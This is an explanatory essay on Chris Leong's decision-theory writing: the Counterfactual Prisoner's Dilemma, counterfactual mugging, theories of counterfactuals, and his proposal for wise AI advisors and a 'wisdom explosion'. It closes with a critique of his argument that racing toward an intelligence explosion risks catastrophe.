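# Chris Leong on decision theory, AI wisdom and building AI safety in Australia

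## Who Chris Leong is, and the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Chris Leong is an Australian writer and organiser who works on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. He posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, and on the EA Forum, its counterpart for the effective altruism movement. He has written a series of posts on what counterfactuals are (descriptions of how things would have gone if something, such as a choice, had been different). He has also proposed building AI systems that give people wise advice, and has run AI safety groups and fellowships in Australia and New Zealand. His thought experiment in decision theory, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, dates from December 2019, and he has said it changed how he thinks about counterfactuals more generally.

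### Omega, Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational. Much of the debate on LessWrong uses thought experiments about Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices perfectly and never lies. The best known is Newcomb's problem. You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed. Omega put $1 million in it if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Omega has already made its prediction and left. Do you take only the closed box, or both?

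Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best causal consequences, holding the past fixed. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever is in it. But people who reason this way get $1,000, while people who take one box get $1 million. Even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly, one-boxers do better on average with these prizes as long as it is right more than 50.05% of the time.

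Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside Omega's model of you. If the output is "one box", Omega will have predicted that, so you take one box. This involves supposing that a fixed procedure gives an output it may not in fact give, which is strange. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares have you suppose a mathematical falsehood when they could have you suppose something ordinary, that you are the kind of agent who picks this option. Schwarz also thinks that FDT gives "insane recommendations" in several cases, including a prisoner's dilemma against your own twin. So the one-boxing reasoning that matters a good deal below is disputed among philosophers.

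Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that you should follow the policy that looked best before you made your observations, where a policy is a full plan for what to do after each thing you might observe. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits it to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. UDT and FDT agree in Newcomb's problem, because you learn nothing relevant before choosing, but they can differ when you observe something first. A person can accept the FDT idea about procedures and still update, discarding every possibility that the evidence has excluded, before asking what the procedure should output. Timeless decision theory, an older relative of FDT, works like that. Arbital distinguishes the two kinds of agent by the problems they can handle. Both can handle problems where their payoff depends on what they do given the observations they really had, but only the updateless agent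 can handle those where it depends on what they would have done given other observations.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives the standard example of that last kind of problem. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you have to decide whether to pay.

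Before the toss, being a payer is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and being a refuser is worth nothing. After the toss, paying looks like throwing away $100. Nesov also blocked the easy ways out. You knew nothing of the game beforehand, so you never had the chance to bind yourself. Omega won't come back. And the coin lands tails in practically every branch of the quantum multiverse, so no other copy of you is off somewhere collecting the prize.

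A follower of CDT refuses and a follower of UDT pays. According to the LessWrong wiki entry on the problem, people broadly agree that anyone who can commit in advance to paying should do so, but they disagree about whether someone who didn't commit should pay. That person wants one thing before the toss and another after it, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents UDT as a theory meant to deal with this conflict.

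Leong asked the forum about the uncommitted person in "Counterfactual Mugging: Why should you pay?", which the mirror site GreaterWrong (2019) dates to 17 December 2019. He leaned towards paying but found the usual arguments for it weak. Someone who refuses to pay can accept that they would have missed out on $10,000 had the coin landed heads, but consider that loss irrelevant because it didn't, so repeating the point doesn't answer them.

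Leong didn't accept that you should pay because you would have committed to paying had you known, since you didn't know and didn't commit. He contrasted this with Newcomb's problem, where if you act as though you had committed to one box, you find that in effect you had, and you are a million dollars richer. In the mugging, if you act as though you had *not* committed, you find that you hadn't, and you keep your $100. He also wasn't satisfied with the answer that you might care about your counterfactual selves, since we can imagine an agent who doesn't. He allowed that even a one-in-fifty chance of being wrong about all this would justify paying a real Omega, but that is advice on hedging and doesn't explain the nature of decisions.

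In the longest answer Leong received, his correspondent argued that anyone thinking now about how to make future decisions will expect more money from a procedure that pays muggers, and so should adopt one. Leong replied that future muggings had never been the difficulty. He wanted a reason to pay the mugger in front of him when he hadn't thought about it beforehand. His correspondent doubted that the question made sense for an agent who appears from nowhere, faces one decision and vanishes, because such an agent hasn't learned anything and could reasonably do anything.

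### The symmetric version

While the discussion was still going, Leong thought of a different kind of argument and found that the LessWrong user cousin_it had independently made the same one in a comment. Leong wrote it up as the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma a few days after the question.

Omega flips a coin and tells you how it landed. Whichever way that is, Omega asks you for $100. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. There are four policies:

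| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay on heads, refuse on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on heads, pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |

The bottom row is the position of someone who pays in Nesov's problem. Leong's game combines two counterfactual muggings that use the same coin toss, with heads and tails swapped in the second.

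In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. We can treat heads-you and tails-you as the players here, although only one of them ever exists. If the other one pays, you get $10,000 by refusing and $9,900 by paying. If the other one refuses, you get $0 by refusing and lose $100 by paying. So refusing is always $100 better, but if both refuse, they get nothing instead of the $9,900 each would get if both paid.

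This removes the refuser's best argument in the original mugging, that refusing saved $100 in the world that actually happened. Here, an agent who consistently ignores the other branch ends up $9,900 poorer in the world that actually happened, however the coin fell. Leong stressed that heads-you and tails-you see different things, so one could cooperate while the other defects, and that neither can persuade the other. The only way he saw to get both to pay was to judge whole policies instead of single acts. He considered judging single acts except in cases structured like a prisoner's dilemma, but called that "an unprincipled fudge". He thought that once you judge policies, the symmetry of the coin makes paying Nesov's mugger the natural choice too, given a reasonable attitude to risk.

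As the table shows, paying on both sides of the coin is guaranteed to beat refusing on both, but it is not guaranteed to beat the mixed policies.

On the side of the coin where a mixed policy refuses, it ends up $100 ahead of paying on both sides. You can only rank paying on both above the mixed policies by averaging over the two sides, and the refuser objects to averaging over a side that you know didn't happen. So the case is an argument against always refusing, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to average.

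Leong also found it hard to imagine a position between ignoring the other branch and counting it fully. One commenter suggested giving the branches you have left behind some fraction of the weight you give your own. In Nesov's problem, if you give the heads branch weight *w*, you pay whenever $10,000 × *w* is more than $100, which means whenever *w* is above 1%. So intermediate positions exist, but at these stakes nearly all of them lead you to pay, as Leong's position does.

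He later extended the case to logical facts. Omega tells you whether the 10,000th digit of pi is odd or even, asks for $100, and pays $10,000 if you would have paid on hearing the opposite. At first Leong assumed that no such version was possible, because a digit of pi, unlike a coin flip, could not have turned out differently. He solved this by having Omega predict only what you would output if you received the input "the digit is odd", which is well defined even when no consistent world matches that input. As before, those who always pay gain $9,900 and those who never pay get nothing.

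### Correlated choices and Principle F

The main objection came from a commenter who agreed that you should pay in Leong's game but denied that this gave any reason to pay in Nesov's. If you pay on seeing heads, you would almost certainly also pay on seeing tails, and Omega knows this. So by paying you bring it about, in the sense that matters in Newcomb's problem, that the actual you gets $10,000. You don't need to care about anyone who doesn't exist or evaluate policies. In counterfactual mugging, paying does nothing for the actual you, so a person can consistently pay in Leong's game and refuse in Nesov's.

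Leong agreed straight away that paying in his game doesn't commit you to paying the mugger. He made a narrower claim instead, that his game is a counterexample to the rule that you should consider only those branches of reality that fit what you know. He thought that refuting this rule removed the strongest objection to paying the mugger. The commenter didn't accept that the game refutes the rule. You know that Omega has predicted what you would do if the coin had landed the other way, and that your behaviour in the two cases is closely linked, so the commenter argued that using those facts is still reasoning about the branch you are in.

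So Leong tried to state the refuser's rule precisely. Under what he called Principle F, if you know some fact F about the world before you decide, F must be true in every counterfactual you construct for that decision. If you have seen heads, the coin shows heads in every option you compare. Principle F leaves open what to assume about your choice on tails, and Leong and the commenter turned out to differ on this. Leong let that choice vary independently of the choice on heads, while the commenter tied the two together.

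Leong's reason was that comparing options requires you to forget some of what you know about yourself. An agent that knows exactly how it decides has only one option consistent with its knowledge, so it can't say that A is better than B. If you erase that self-knowledge, you can again imagine paying on heads and refusing on tails. The commenter replied that Principle F confuses facts that depend on your decision with facts that don't. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues you from the desert only if the driver foresees that you will pay once you reach town. In town you know that you got the lift, but if you hold that fact fixed and keep your money, you are the sort of person the driver leaves behind. On independence, the commenter thought the whole point of FDT was that such choices rarely differ. If two copies of an agent are in a prisoner's dilemma, one in a room with green walls and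 one in a room with blue, you should still expect them to do the same thing, and the commenter thought the difference between heads and tails was like the difference in wall colour.

After thinking it over, Leong told the commenter that the objection was correct. An agent can know that it will act the same way on heads and tails without yet knowing which way, and it can sensibly treat Omega's prediction as depending on its act. But he proposed a repair in which Omega asks for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. A consistent agent's willingness to pay on heads then doesn't automatically imply that it would pay on tails, and he suspected that you would have to consider strategies after all.

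The repair is too weak. Let *r* be the probability that you pay on the other side of the coin if you pay on this side, minus that probability if you refuse. Paying then raises your expected prize by $10,000 × *r*, which covers the $100 when *r* is above 1% and the $200 when *r* is above 2%. The commenter needs only a link of a few percentage points between your two choices, so it doesn't matter that changing the price removes the guarantee that they match. Hardly anyone who would pay $100 for a chance at $10,000 would refuse to pay $200.

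A much higher price works better. Suppose tails costs $9,000. Paying on tails is then worthwhile only if the link exceeds 90%, so an agent with a link of, say, 50% refuses there. On heads, the same agent can work out that it would refuse on tails and that paying would therefore earn nothing, so it refuses there too. It gets nothing either way, whereas paying on both sides would have left it with $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails. This agent loses by making its choices one at a time, and choosing a policy for both sides would avoid the loss. But here the agent profits from the policy on both sides of the coin, while in Nesov's problem it doesn't profit on tails. Changing the prices can't remove that difference, because a version in which the agent gained nothing on tails would be counterfactual mugging again.

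### The refined version

By the start of May 2026, Leong had published a new version of the dilemma in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. He was prompted by a remark from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, which he read in a post by Ihor Kendiukhov. Garrabrant considers expected utility maximisation a mistake. Every argument for it that Garrabrant knows of assumes that once you make an observation, you stop caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently. Leong calls this indifference "decision-theoretic consequentialism", and he wanted a case that would "explode" it. He also felt the original dilemma had explained less than he had hoped.

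The order of events matters, and Leong added a step-by-step list after readers got lost. Omega flips a coin, predicts what you would have chosen had it landed the other way, and seals the written prediction in an envelope. Then it explains the whole scenario, including how the coin landed and what is still to come, and asks you for $1. After you decide, Omega opens the envelope. If it predicted that you would not have paid, it does you $1 million worth of damage.

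However the coin lands, someone who pays on both sides loses $1, and someone who refuses on both loses $1 million. Under a mixed policy, the refusing side loses nothing and the paying side loses $1,000,001. This is the same dilemma with a far more lopsided trade, which makes it more vivid. Refusing saves you a dollar but loses your other self a million, and their refusal does the same to you. But the lopsidedness also helps the earlier objector, because the link between your two choices now needs to be only one in a million for paying to be worth it on ordinary Newcomb grounds.

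The discussion under the post supports this. One sceptic refused to pay because the punishment seemed to fall only on a hypothetical self: "Every route to me getting punished goes through my non-existent alter." The most careful reply was that Omega's prediction is a fact within the story. The prediction and your decision have a common cause, the way you decide, so a person who announces a policy of refusing should expect the punishment. This answers the sceptic well. It is the argument from correlated choice, which doesn't rely on caring about worlds that didn't happen.

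Another reader noticed that the original involves a bribe and the new version a threat. On a view the reader attributed to Yudkowsky, you should give in to bribes, to encourage people to offer them, and refuse extortion, to discourage it. The answer was to stipulate that nobody will ever find out, that you can't deter Omega and that it will never do this again. The stipulation is fair, and it changes whether refusing helps. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied describes a blackmailer who makes a threat only after predicting that the victim will pay. A known policy of refusing protects you from that blackmailer, but Leong's Omega turns up regardless, so the policy just costs you a million dollars.

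Another objection was that your strategy might depend on predicting Omega while Omega is predicting you, in which case it isn't clear that a perfect prediction is possible. The suggested fix was a time limit, after which Omega counts you as having refused. The objector answered that the problem would then be about what an imperfect reasoner should do, which depends on the details of the imperfection and teaches us less. That may be true for the general theory of ideal choice, but working out the payoffs only requires a definite answer from you on heads and another on tails, and a time limit guarantees both.

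In the last exchange, a commenter asked whether anyone could prove that UDT always does at least as well as CDT, and suspected that CDT was "vulnerable but not dominated". Someone replied that the answer depends on which problems count. The discussion of Nesov's original post contains an example. A commenter there invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is the better policy only when *p* is below about 33%. (A calculation in that thread gives 9/29, or 31%, because it enters the $100 as $1,000.) An updateless agent who takes No-mega into account can still choose the better policy for a given *p*.

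The same commenter asked Leong what his refined version should teach supporters of CDT who already know that they lose to Omega. Leong replied by asking which option in counterfactual mugging counts as biting the bullet. His question was fair, but the commenter had a point, because committed two-boxers have already accepted leaving Newcomb's problem with $1,000 instead of a million and can accept this loss in the same way. One-boxers can pay Omega its dollar because their choices are correlated, and still refuse Nesov's mugger. The argument should instead move people who refused the mugger simply because they thought only the actual branch counts, and who had not considered how their choice in one branch bears on what happens in the other. Leong was drawn to that view himself, and has written that he was quite sceptical of paying the mugger until he found the symmetric case.

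## What counterfactuals are: erasure, circularity and a change of world-picture

Leong wants us to judge whole policies by comparing what would happen under each one, including those we don't follow. If we are deterministic, it is unclear what an agent compares when it chooses, because given its exact state and surroundings it can do only one thing, and every alternative contradicts the facts. Leong published a series of answers to this problem between 2018 and 2022 and later revised several of them.

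FDT makes the puzzle especially awkward because it relies on contradictory suppositions, known as logical counterfactuals. If your decision procedure is a function *f* that outputs *a* in situation *x*, then *f*(*x*) = *b* is false in the same way as 1 + 1 = 3, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

### Raw counterfactuals and decision counterfactuals

In August 2018, Leong suggested that logical counterfactuals have more to do with what you know than with the world itself. Suppose you and a stranger each choose A or B. If you learn that the stranger will choose A, your choice seems to have no bearing on theirs. If you learn that the stranger will choose the same as you, the two choices seem linked. Both statements can be true of the same pair of people, and you could learn one while the stranger learns the other.

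He developed this in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (January 2019). He defined a raw counterfactual as an alternative model of the world, made by changing parts of a causal model while keeping it consistent. A decision counterfactual, the kind CDT uses, leaves everything as it was up to the moment of choice and then changes only the choice. If you actually defect in a prisoner's dilemma, then in the decision counterfactual you are still the kind of person who defects until the last moment, when you "magically cooperate".

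Leong thinks decision counterfactuals are useful because they approximate raw ones. Someone who cooperated would have had a slightly different brain and so a slightly different past, but working out that past takes a lot of effort and usually doesn't change the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem the past does affect the payoffs, because Omega examined your past self. If you change the choice and leave the prediction alone, you get a world where a perfect predictor was wrong. With raw counterfactuals, you compare a world where you one-box and get $1 million with a world where you two-box and get $1,000.

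FDT changes the prediction along with the choice, which Leong counts as an improvement, but it still supposes that *f*(*x*) = *b* when *f* actually returns something else. He would remove this contradiction by replacing *f*, wherever someone runs or predicts it, with a different function *f*′ for which *f*′(*x*) really is *b*. But *f*′ has to resemble *f* in certain ways that he didn't specify. This is a large gap, because the choice of *f*′ could change a great deal else about the world.

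### Erasing what you know

In some problems only one option is consistent with what you know. In Transparent Newcomb, you can see into both boxes. Omega puts $1 million in the big box only if it predicts that you would take that box alone on seeing it full. The small box holds $1,000. You look, and the million is there. If Omega is perfect, you must be going to one-box, because a two-boxer wouldn't be looking at a million dollars. So there is nothing to compare, unless you forget something. Leong's procedure was:

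1. Forget which choice you are going to make.
2. Forget that the big box is full, because that gives the choice away.
3. Consider all the agents you might now be. Those who one-box see the million and get it. Those who two-box see an empty box and get $1,000.
4. One-boxers do better, so you should one-box.

One problem is that Omega has to predict what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, which no two-boxer can see. Leong instead had Omega predict what you would output on receiving an *input* that represents a full box, an approach he later reused for the digits of pi. The third step also needs more care than he gave it. Someone who would take both boxes if the big one were full, but takes only the big one when it is empty, is a one-boxer who gets nothing. You have to sort agents by how they would respond to a full box, and then the comparison is between $1 million and at most $1,000.

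How much you erase also matters. Suppose someone will later offer one-boxers a choice of $1,000 or $2,000, and two-boxers a choice of nothing or $10 million. If you forget that you like money, you can't tell what you would choose later, so one-boxing no longer has a definite payoff. Leong's answer was to choose a policy for all three decisions at once. The best policy that starts with one-boxing earns $1,002,000 and the best that starts with two-boxing earns $10,001,000, so you should two-box in this case.

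A simpler-looking case has caused trouble for people who design agents that reason by mathematical proof. An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own source code, searches for proofs of what each action would earn, and acts on the first proof it finds that ranks them. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent proved P, it would take the $5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this about itself, and by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can prove P. The agent may well prove P, then, and take the $5.

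One fix is known as playing chicken with the universe. If the agent proves that it will take some action, it immediately does something else. A sound agent therefore never proves its action in advance, which blocks the bad proof. Leong preferred to erase the agent's knowledge about itself. An agent that knows it maximises money has only one action consistent with its knowledge, so he thought it should forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*, which is highest when *p* is zero. He described the proof-based methods as "tricks that allow us to act as though we've forgotten without forgetting".

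This gets the right answer, but only because somebody outside the problem chose what the agent should forget. A commenter under the post objected that "the notion of forgetting has so many free parameters" that it hardly reduces the problem. The commenter wanted to design an agent that knows its own code and still takes the $10, using reasoning that also works in other cases. Leong replied that virtue ethics has many free parameters too, and that he was working on the earlier question of how an outside observer, given a complete description of a world with an agent in it, could say whether the agent chose well.

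The commenter also thought that agents can sensibly consider impossible options. In the commenter's example, Omega cooks you dinner, choosing only from dishes it predicts you will eat. If it serves you something horrible, you know you are going to eat it. But you should be someone who would refuse, because then Omega never serves it. Leong answered that this rates you on whether you can end up in the situation, not on what you do there. That is accurate, but his own method rates the two-boxer in Transparent Newcomb the same way.

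For a long time Leong thought that the $5 and $10 problem only affected systems that use the logical "if" where they need a counterfactual one. In 2022 Jessica Taylor, who also writes about the theory of agents, pointed out that evidential decision theory can fail too. That theory ranks each act by the value you should expect, given that you perform it. An agent certain that it will take the $5 gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so it can't calculate that act's expected value. Leong accepted that the problem was broader than he had realised.

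He had already found limits in erasure himself. In January 2019 he thought other kinds of counterfactual had meaning only insofar as they derived from raw ones. By September he thought that since we construct counterfactuals, we shouldn't expect to find one objectively true definition, although he still found raw ones particularly natural.

Then, in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (November 2019), he wrote that it had always felt shaky to forget the premise that you have seen a full box. He preferred to *relax* it instead, so that "you see a full box" becomes "you see a full box, or the predictor simulates you seeing one". A two-boxer can satisfy the second condition, so both choices are consistent again. The calculation hardly changes, but it is easier to argue that the relaxed version is still the same problem.

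Leong said that relaxing that assumption, and not the one that Omega is perfect, was a matter of social convention. A commenter wrote a short computer program in which two-boxing was consistent, and asked what was wrong with it. Leong replied that someone still had to justify treating the program as the problem, because people normally describe the problem as *you* seeing the box and don't mention a simulation. The commenter concluded that Leong was justifying what people already do, and saw no disagreement. But two-boxers who insist that the money is right there in front of them follow a different convention, and Leong's appeal to custom gives them no reason to change it.

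### Can we explain counterfactuals without using them?

If we construct counterfactuals, we need a reason to construct them one way rather than another. In June 2021 Leong asked why we don't use crazy ones, such as that the world would explode if he published his post. The reason is presumably that agents who think like that do worse. But to judge that they do worse, we have to imagine the worlds they might find themselves in and compare how they would get on, which already takes counterfactuals. And an agent that considers a certain set of worlds possible will judge other agents by that set, and so approve of its own choice.

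In January 2022 he offered $1,000 for the best post engaging with the idea, and gave his argument in four steps:

1. The philosopher David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as ours. If we reject that as absurd, counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction. Either they are built into how we make sense of things, or we adopted them to get around in the world.
2. If they are built in, we can understand them only by using them and describing what we see.
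3. If we adopted them, we justify them by imagining ourselves with different ways of thinking, in a variety of circumstances. Both kinds of imagining are counterfactual.
4. Either way, we can't characterise counterfactuals without already having the concept.

Leong considered the objection that needing counterfactuals to justify using them is different from needing them to understand the idea. He replied that we could shuffle symbols without the concept, but we wouldn't understand what we were doing, and even describing the shuffling takes sentences like "if given this string, do that". This reply conflates two kinds of "if". "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is about what happened, whereas "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual. A rule for handling strings needs only the first kind. So his argument is good evidence that we need counterfactuals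 to defend our choice of counterfactuals, but the fourth step is a stronger claim.

Leong didn't think the circularity was fatal, since any justification has to start somewhere. He compared his view to Kant's view that we bring certain basic concepts to experience and can't step outside them. Unlike Kant, he thought evidence could revise the starting point, as relativity revised our ideas of space and time. He also admitted he had trouble explaining how the insight would help anyone produce a theory of counterfactuals.

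The prize went to the LessWrong user tailcalled for *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022). In tailcalled's view, we made counterfactuals up but causality is real. The universe seems to have begun in a highly ordered state and run forwards by fixed laws, and its steady increase in disorder is hard to explain otherwise. Counterfactuals are altered copies of this causal process that we use to ask questions about it.

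Evolution gives a less circular account of why we have counterfactuals. It works through actual organisms with slightly different DNA, some of which reproduce more, rather than through imagined alternatives. So we can replace "agents do better if they reason causally" with "agents that reason causally have become more common". As tailcalled conceded, some circularity may return when we say that the reasoning is *why* they became common.

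The winning entry also included a sketch of a proof that if you are about to switch on an AI whose code affects the world only through its outputs, you should want it to follow CDT. This is because CDT picks the outputs with the best consequences. The proof also assumes unlimited computing power and that you care only about consequences, and tailcalled said none of the assumptions was realistic. For instance, if you publish the code, others can read it and predict the AI, which then faces the Newcomb-like problems that Leong most wanted to understand. Evolution may explain why people have counterfactuals, but it gives little guidance about which ones to use with Omega.

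Other readers thought there was no special problem to solve. Zack M. Davis pointed to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as a network of variables joined by arrows. You learn from observation how the weather, a sprinkler and a wet pavement depend on one another. To find out what would happen if someone turned the sprinkler on, you set that variable to "on" and cut the arrows leading into it. Leong replied that this approach belongs with CDT and doesn't solve Newcomb's problem. He also wondered whether the idea of a variable already involves counterfactuals, since it suggests that a switch that was on could have been off, but left the question open.

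Leong's first reply isn't decisive. Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, mentioned a talk he had given on solving Newcomb-type problems with causal graphs. You can draw an arrow from the kind of person you are to Omega's prediction and another to your choice, and treat yourself as choosing what kind of person to be. But somebody has to decide that this is what you are choosing, because the graph doesn't determine it.

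Another user, Darmani, argued that there is no circle because we can build counterfactuals out of two simpler operations, prediction and intervention. In a discussion that opens with the question *Is the explanation in the post somehow not an explanation of counterfactuals?*, a sceptic objected that talk of intervening assumes that we could intervene or not, when only one of these can happen. The defender could only recommend the first chapter of Pearl's book. The sceptic was right on this point, because Leong was asking where we get the idea of an intervention, and Pearl tells us how to calculate with interventions once we have that idea.

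Gordon Seidoh Worley agreed that there is a circle but thought it was an ordinary one. You can't justify any claim without a standard, or any standard without relying on some claims, and in practice we stop wherever suits our purposes. Leong replied that probability might well be circular in the same way, but that counterfactuals turn up everywhere, while our understanding of chairs doesn't seem circular like that. He had earlier called counterfactuals part of our map of the world, but was now inclined to call them part of what we use to draw it. If Worley is right, though, the circularity doesn't particularly help us with Newcomb's problem, because it affects every theory of counterfactuals equally.

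Taylor had proposed two alternatives to logical counterfactuals in April 2020. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A, takes action X, and later confirms that A always outputs X in that situation. It still feels that it could have taken action Y. One option is to say that there is no fact about what would have happened if it had. The robot was only uncertain beforehand and reasoned about what would follow from each action. But then an observer who knows that only X was possible cannot judge whether X was a good choice. Taylor came to prefer the second option, which says that if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been B instead, and it would have seen B when it looked. This avoids a contradiction but requires the past to vary with the robot's choice.

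Leong strongly approved of Taylor's criticism of logical counterfactuals and found the second option promising. He thought it still needed a justification, and that looking for one would lead back to his circle. He also disliked Taylor's use of "free will" because he thought the term was too loaded to help.

Abram Demski, another writer on decision theory, raised a problem for Taylor that also affects Leong's raw counterfactuals. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite that experience. The most plausible world containing such a robot might be very unlike ours, and going right might pay $100 there. The robot would then go right for a bad reason. Taylor replied that imagining the code of a perfect maximiser going right is even stranger. That may be so, but Demski's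 example shows that a consistent counterfactual can still lead to a bad decision.

### Keeping the past fixed or keeping the problem consistent

In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (July 2022), Leong said he hadn't known how to reason inside a circle until a call with the researcher Stephen Casper gave him an example to work with. Casper imagines someone outside the universe using CDT to pick the code for an agent inside it, and argues that the agent should use FDT. Leong used reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and judgements until they fit together, to explain why we might trust CDT's recommendation even if CDT is mistaken. We have to start from some way of thinking, and it may lead us to a better one. Almost the same set-up had led tailcalled to CDT, because in tailcalled's version the world responds only to the agent's outputs, whereas a predictor also responds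 to the agent's code.

In August Leong offered a new explanation for why counterfactuals are confusing. We begin with a picture of the world in which several choices are really open to us, and the best choice is just the best of those. Science then gives us a deterministic picture in which only one is open. (He didn't think quantum mechanics changed this, since randomness doesn't give us free will.) He called the move between the two pictures an ontological shift, an ontology being an account of what exists. He argued that the confusion comes largely from trying to carry the idea of a best choice into the second picture, which has no natural place for it.

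In Newcomb's problem, we want the options to share a past, so that it is fair to compare them. We also want each option to be consistent with the problem, so that Omega's prediction matches the choice, the million is there only if Omega predicted one-boxing, and each moment follows from the last by the laws of physics. These aims conflict, because if we hold the past fixed, Omega is wrong in one of the options. If we let the past vary instead, the one-boxer faces a full box and the two-boxer an empty one, and it isn't clear that we are comparing two choices in the same situation.

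Leong therefore withdrew his claim that he could prove the case for one-boxing by showing that it doesn't require your choice to cause Omega's earlier prediction. He now saw that he also had to explain why consistency should matter more than a shared past. He might once have said that the consistency conditions define the problem, but that would settle the matter by convention, and what people conventionally do doesn't establish what they should do. This was a retreat from his position of November 2019. He hoped instead that studying how evolution gave us both demands would help reconcile them. It may not help much, since our ancestors could guess at one another's intentions but never met a perfect predictor.

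He returned to one-boxing in *Decisions* (December 2022), where he made a case for consistency that he admitted was inconclusive. In Newcomb-like problems we have to let a choice have at least some effects on the past, and he couldn't see a good way to allow only some of them. Once the past varies at all, we lose the main advantage of keeping it fixed, so we may as well let it vary fully. The last step is doubtful. Two situations that differ only in Omega's prediction are easier to compare than two with different histories all the way back, and Demski's robot goes wrong because too much else changes with its choice.

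Leong then modelled a decision as an agent outside all the universes picking the one with the highest utility. Nothing inside a universe predicts this outside agent, so we can think of it as having free will in the ordinary sense. It prefers the universe where you one-box and get $1 million. Leong handled Transparent Newcomb by reading "you see $1 million" as a statement about the actual world only, so the box can be empty in the counterfactual where you two-box. This is neater than erasing what you saw or adding a simulation. But he assumed throughout that the universes are fair to compare. Two-boxers deny this, and he had said in August that he couldn't yet justify it.

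He noted that his model strongly resembled timeless decision theory, and promised an article on counterfactual mugging and updatelessness. GreaterWrong's *Counterfactuals* index lists posts up to April 2025, but none by him after *Decisions*. In his refined dilemma of 2026, he discussed caring about worlds that didn't happen, but left open how to construct the alternatives and why it is fair to compare them.

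## Wise AI advisors and the idea of a wisdom explosion

By autumn 2024, Leong had turned from how an ideal agent should choose to how AI could help real people choose well. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Wisdom*, a talk for Effective Altruism New Zealand in Wellington that October, he argued that machine learning researchers had made a crucial mistake by concentrating on intelligence. He wanted them to train for wisdom, and in particular to build wise AI advisors. He told a reader on the EA Forum that with advisors, "the agency comes from the humans". Two of his essays on the subject together won third prize that year in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, run by the research group AI Impacts.

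### The wisdom explosion

In an intelligence explosion, an AI improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve itself further, and so on. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong proposes aiming for a wisdom explosion, which he defines as "pretty much the same thing as an intelligence explosion, but with wisdom instead". He concedes that this is vague, and invites readers to apply the argument to whatever kind of wisdom they think matters most. His own example is a coalition of AI safety groups that plan and coordinate wisely, and persuade people without manipulating them.

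The system that improves could be a single AI, but Leong prefers one made up of people and AIs together, in one organisation or several. For instance, if an AI learns by imitating wise people, those people can consult it, become wiser and then give it better examples to learn from. He especially likes the version with several organisations because they could pool their resources and bring about change through a process many people take part in, without relying on one group to take a single decisive action.

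Leong expects wisdom to build on itself because wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and seeing which of their assumptions to question. This explains how the process could start, but not how far it would go. If the first round brings ten units of improvement and each later round brings half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twenty. Leong only needs the growth to reach a level somewhat above human wisdom, but he gives no reason to expect the gains to last that long. Wisdom could also decline, since people with poor judgement may choose poor advisors and grow more confident in their mistakes. He thinks avoiding this requires fairly little, mainly not being so ideological that you can't change course.

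Leong begins his case for wisdom by outlining why he thinks pursuing an intelligence explosion would probably end in catastrophe. He expects AI capabilities to spread because the open-source community is strong, researchers advance their careers by publishing, and espionage is hard to prevent. He adds that attackers have the advantage because they only need to succeed once. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But this advantage is decisive only if one success is catastrophic and defenders can't use AI to lower each attack's chance of success, and he doesn't argue for either condition.

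As capabilities spread, developers have to race to keep their lead. Leong thinks this favours the reckless, who gain resources by hurrying, while responsible people need time to work out what to do. He also thinks governments are too slow to adapt, and he expects reckless developers to use their political influence to make policy worse. These last steps are plausible, but he offers little argument for them.

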